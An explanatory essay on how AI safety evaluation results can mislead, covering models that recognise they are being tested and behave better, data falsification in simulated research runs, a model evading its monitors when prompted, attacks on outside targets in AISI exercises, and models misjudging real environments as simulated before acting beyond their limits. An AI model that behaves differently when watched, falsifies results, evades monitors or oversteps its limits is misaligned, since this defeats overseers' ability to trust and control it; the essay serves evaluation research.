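A model may behave better because it has recognised that it is being tested. Let $a$ be the share of test prompts that it recognises, $u$ its unsafe rate on prompts it takes for real use, and $v$ its unsafe rate on prompts it recognises as tests. The measured rate is

$$\text{unsafe rate} = (1-a)\,u + a\,v.$$

If $v$ is lower than $u$, an increase in recognition lowers the measured rate even when behaviour in real use stays the same.

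Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

Suppose two models recognise 27.7% and 41.1% of test prompts as tests, and both are unsafe on 5.5% of the prompts they don't recognise and on none of those they do. Their measured unsafe rates would be 4.0% and 3.2%. This difference in recognition alone would produce about three quarters of the one-point gain in the invented case, and users would see no improvement.

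Apollo also reported that, in a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Yet Apollo does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

OpenAI also checked for test awareness in its simulation of coding tasks. Astra showed it in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain.

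However, a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so. A check that relies on the model's own words will miss those cases, and will miss more of them if newer models write down less of their reasoning.

OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was by showing a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, pairs of records, one original and one simulated. The judge mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this better evidence about recognition than the rates of stated awareness. But the judge's difficulty doesn't prove that Astra had the same difficulty while working inside the simulation.

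Recognising a simulation can also make a model look less safe, because a model that believes it is in one may be careless, expecting no real consequences. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had recognised the simulation, the 12% rate would overstate the danger in real use. AISI is running further experiments to find out. It also notes that models from other companies have wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that misbehaves only when it believes its environment is simulated could therefore still do so in a real one.

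Developers can directly test how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by varying how realistic a scenario looks while keeping the request the same. If the safety gain shrinks as the scenarios become more realistic, part of it probably comes from the model recognizing that it is being tested.

### From test results to real use

Measuring safety on real traffic avoids many of these problems, and some readers consider it the more important measurement. thezvi argues that occasional hateful output under a jailbreak matters little if it is rare in practice. Production data can also reveal changes that tests miss, such as the shifts in extremist content that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT.

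But real traffic changes between releases. Suppose the old and new models in the invented case have unsafe rates of 4% and 3% on dangerous requests and zero on all others. If dangerous requests grow from 1% to 2% of traffic, the overall unsafe rate rises from 0.04% to 0.06%, even though the new model is safer on dangerous requests. If the developer bans many abusive accounts, the rate can fall without any change in the model.

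Access rules make such shifts likely. OpenAI can make Astra more cautious for users it considers high-risk, and it gives approved biology and security researchers more freedom. Average rates therefore depend on how many users are in each group. Replaying the same past conversations with both models, as in the Codex simulation, keeps the mix of requests constant. But OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and the company treats the simulation's result as a signal about internal risk rather than a direct measure of safety for customers.

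Production rates also include only detected failures. A user who gets help with a crime has no reason to report it, and an automated monitor may miss it. Missed failures are a particular concern for Astra, because OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to.

The safeguards around a model further complicate the comparison. In OpenAI's simulated office work, harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra, again a reduction of 82%. But users normally get the model with instructions on when to ask for approval. With those instructions, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, a reduction of 63%. Users therefore saw an improvement of 5 points, about a third of the 15-point improvement without the instructions, because the instructions had already prevented many of Sol's failures.

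OpenAI stated that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledged that they could cause friction for legitimate users. The increase could come from better detection, but it could also come from a lower threshold for blocking or more harmful requests, so it does not establish that the whole system is safer. To judge the result, a reader would need to know how much harmful activity still gets through and how much legitimate work the safeguards stop.

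Developers can also release the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A test of Fable with its safeguards on would provide little evidence about the risk from Mythos.

Total harm depends on use and severity as well as the failure rate. In the Codex simulation, Astra's rate of severe flags was 47% of Sol's. If Astra handled more than 2.15 times as many tasks as Sol, it would produce more severe incidents in total. Each incident could also be worse, because Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. Someone choosing between the two models for the same task should compare the rates, but a regulator concerned with total incidents also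 needs to know how many people use each model and what they allow it to do.
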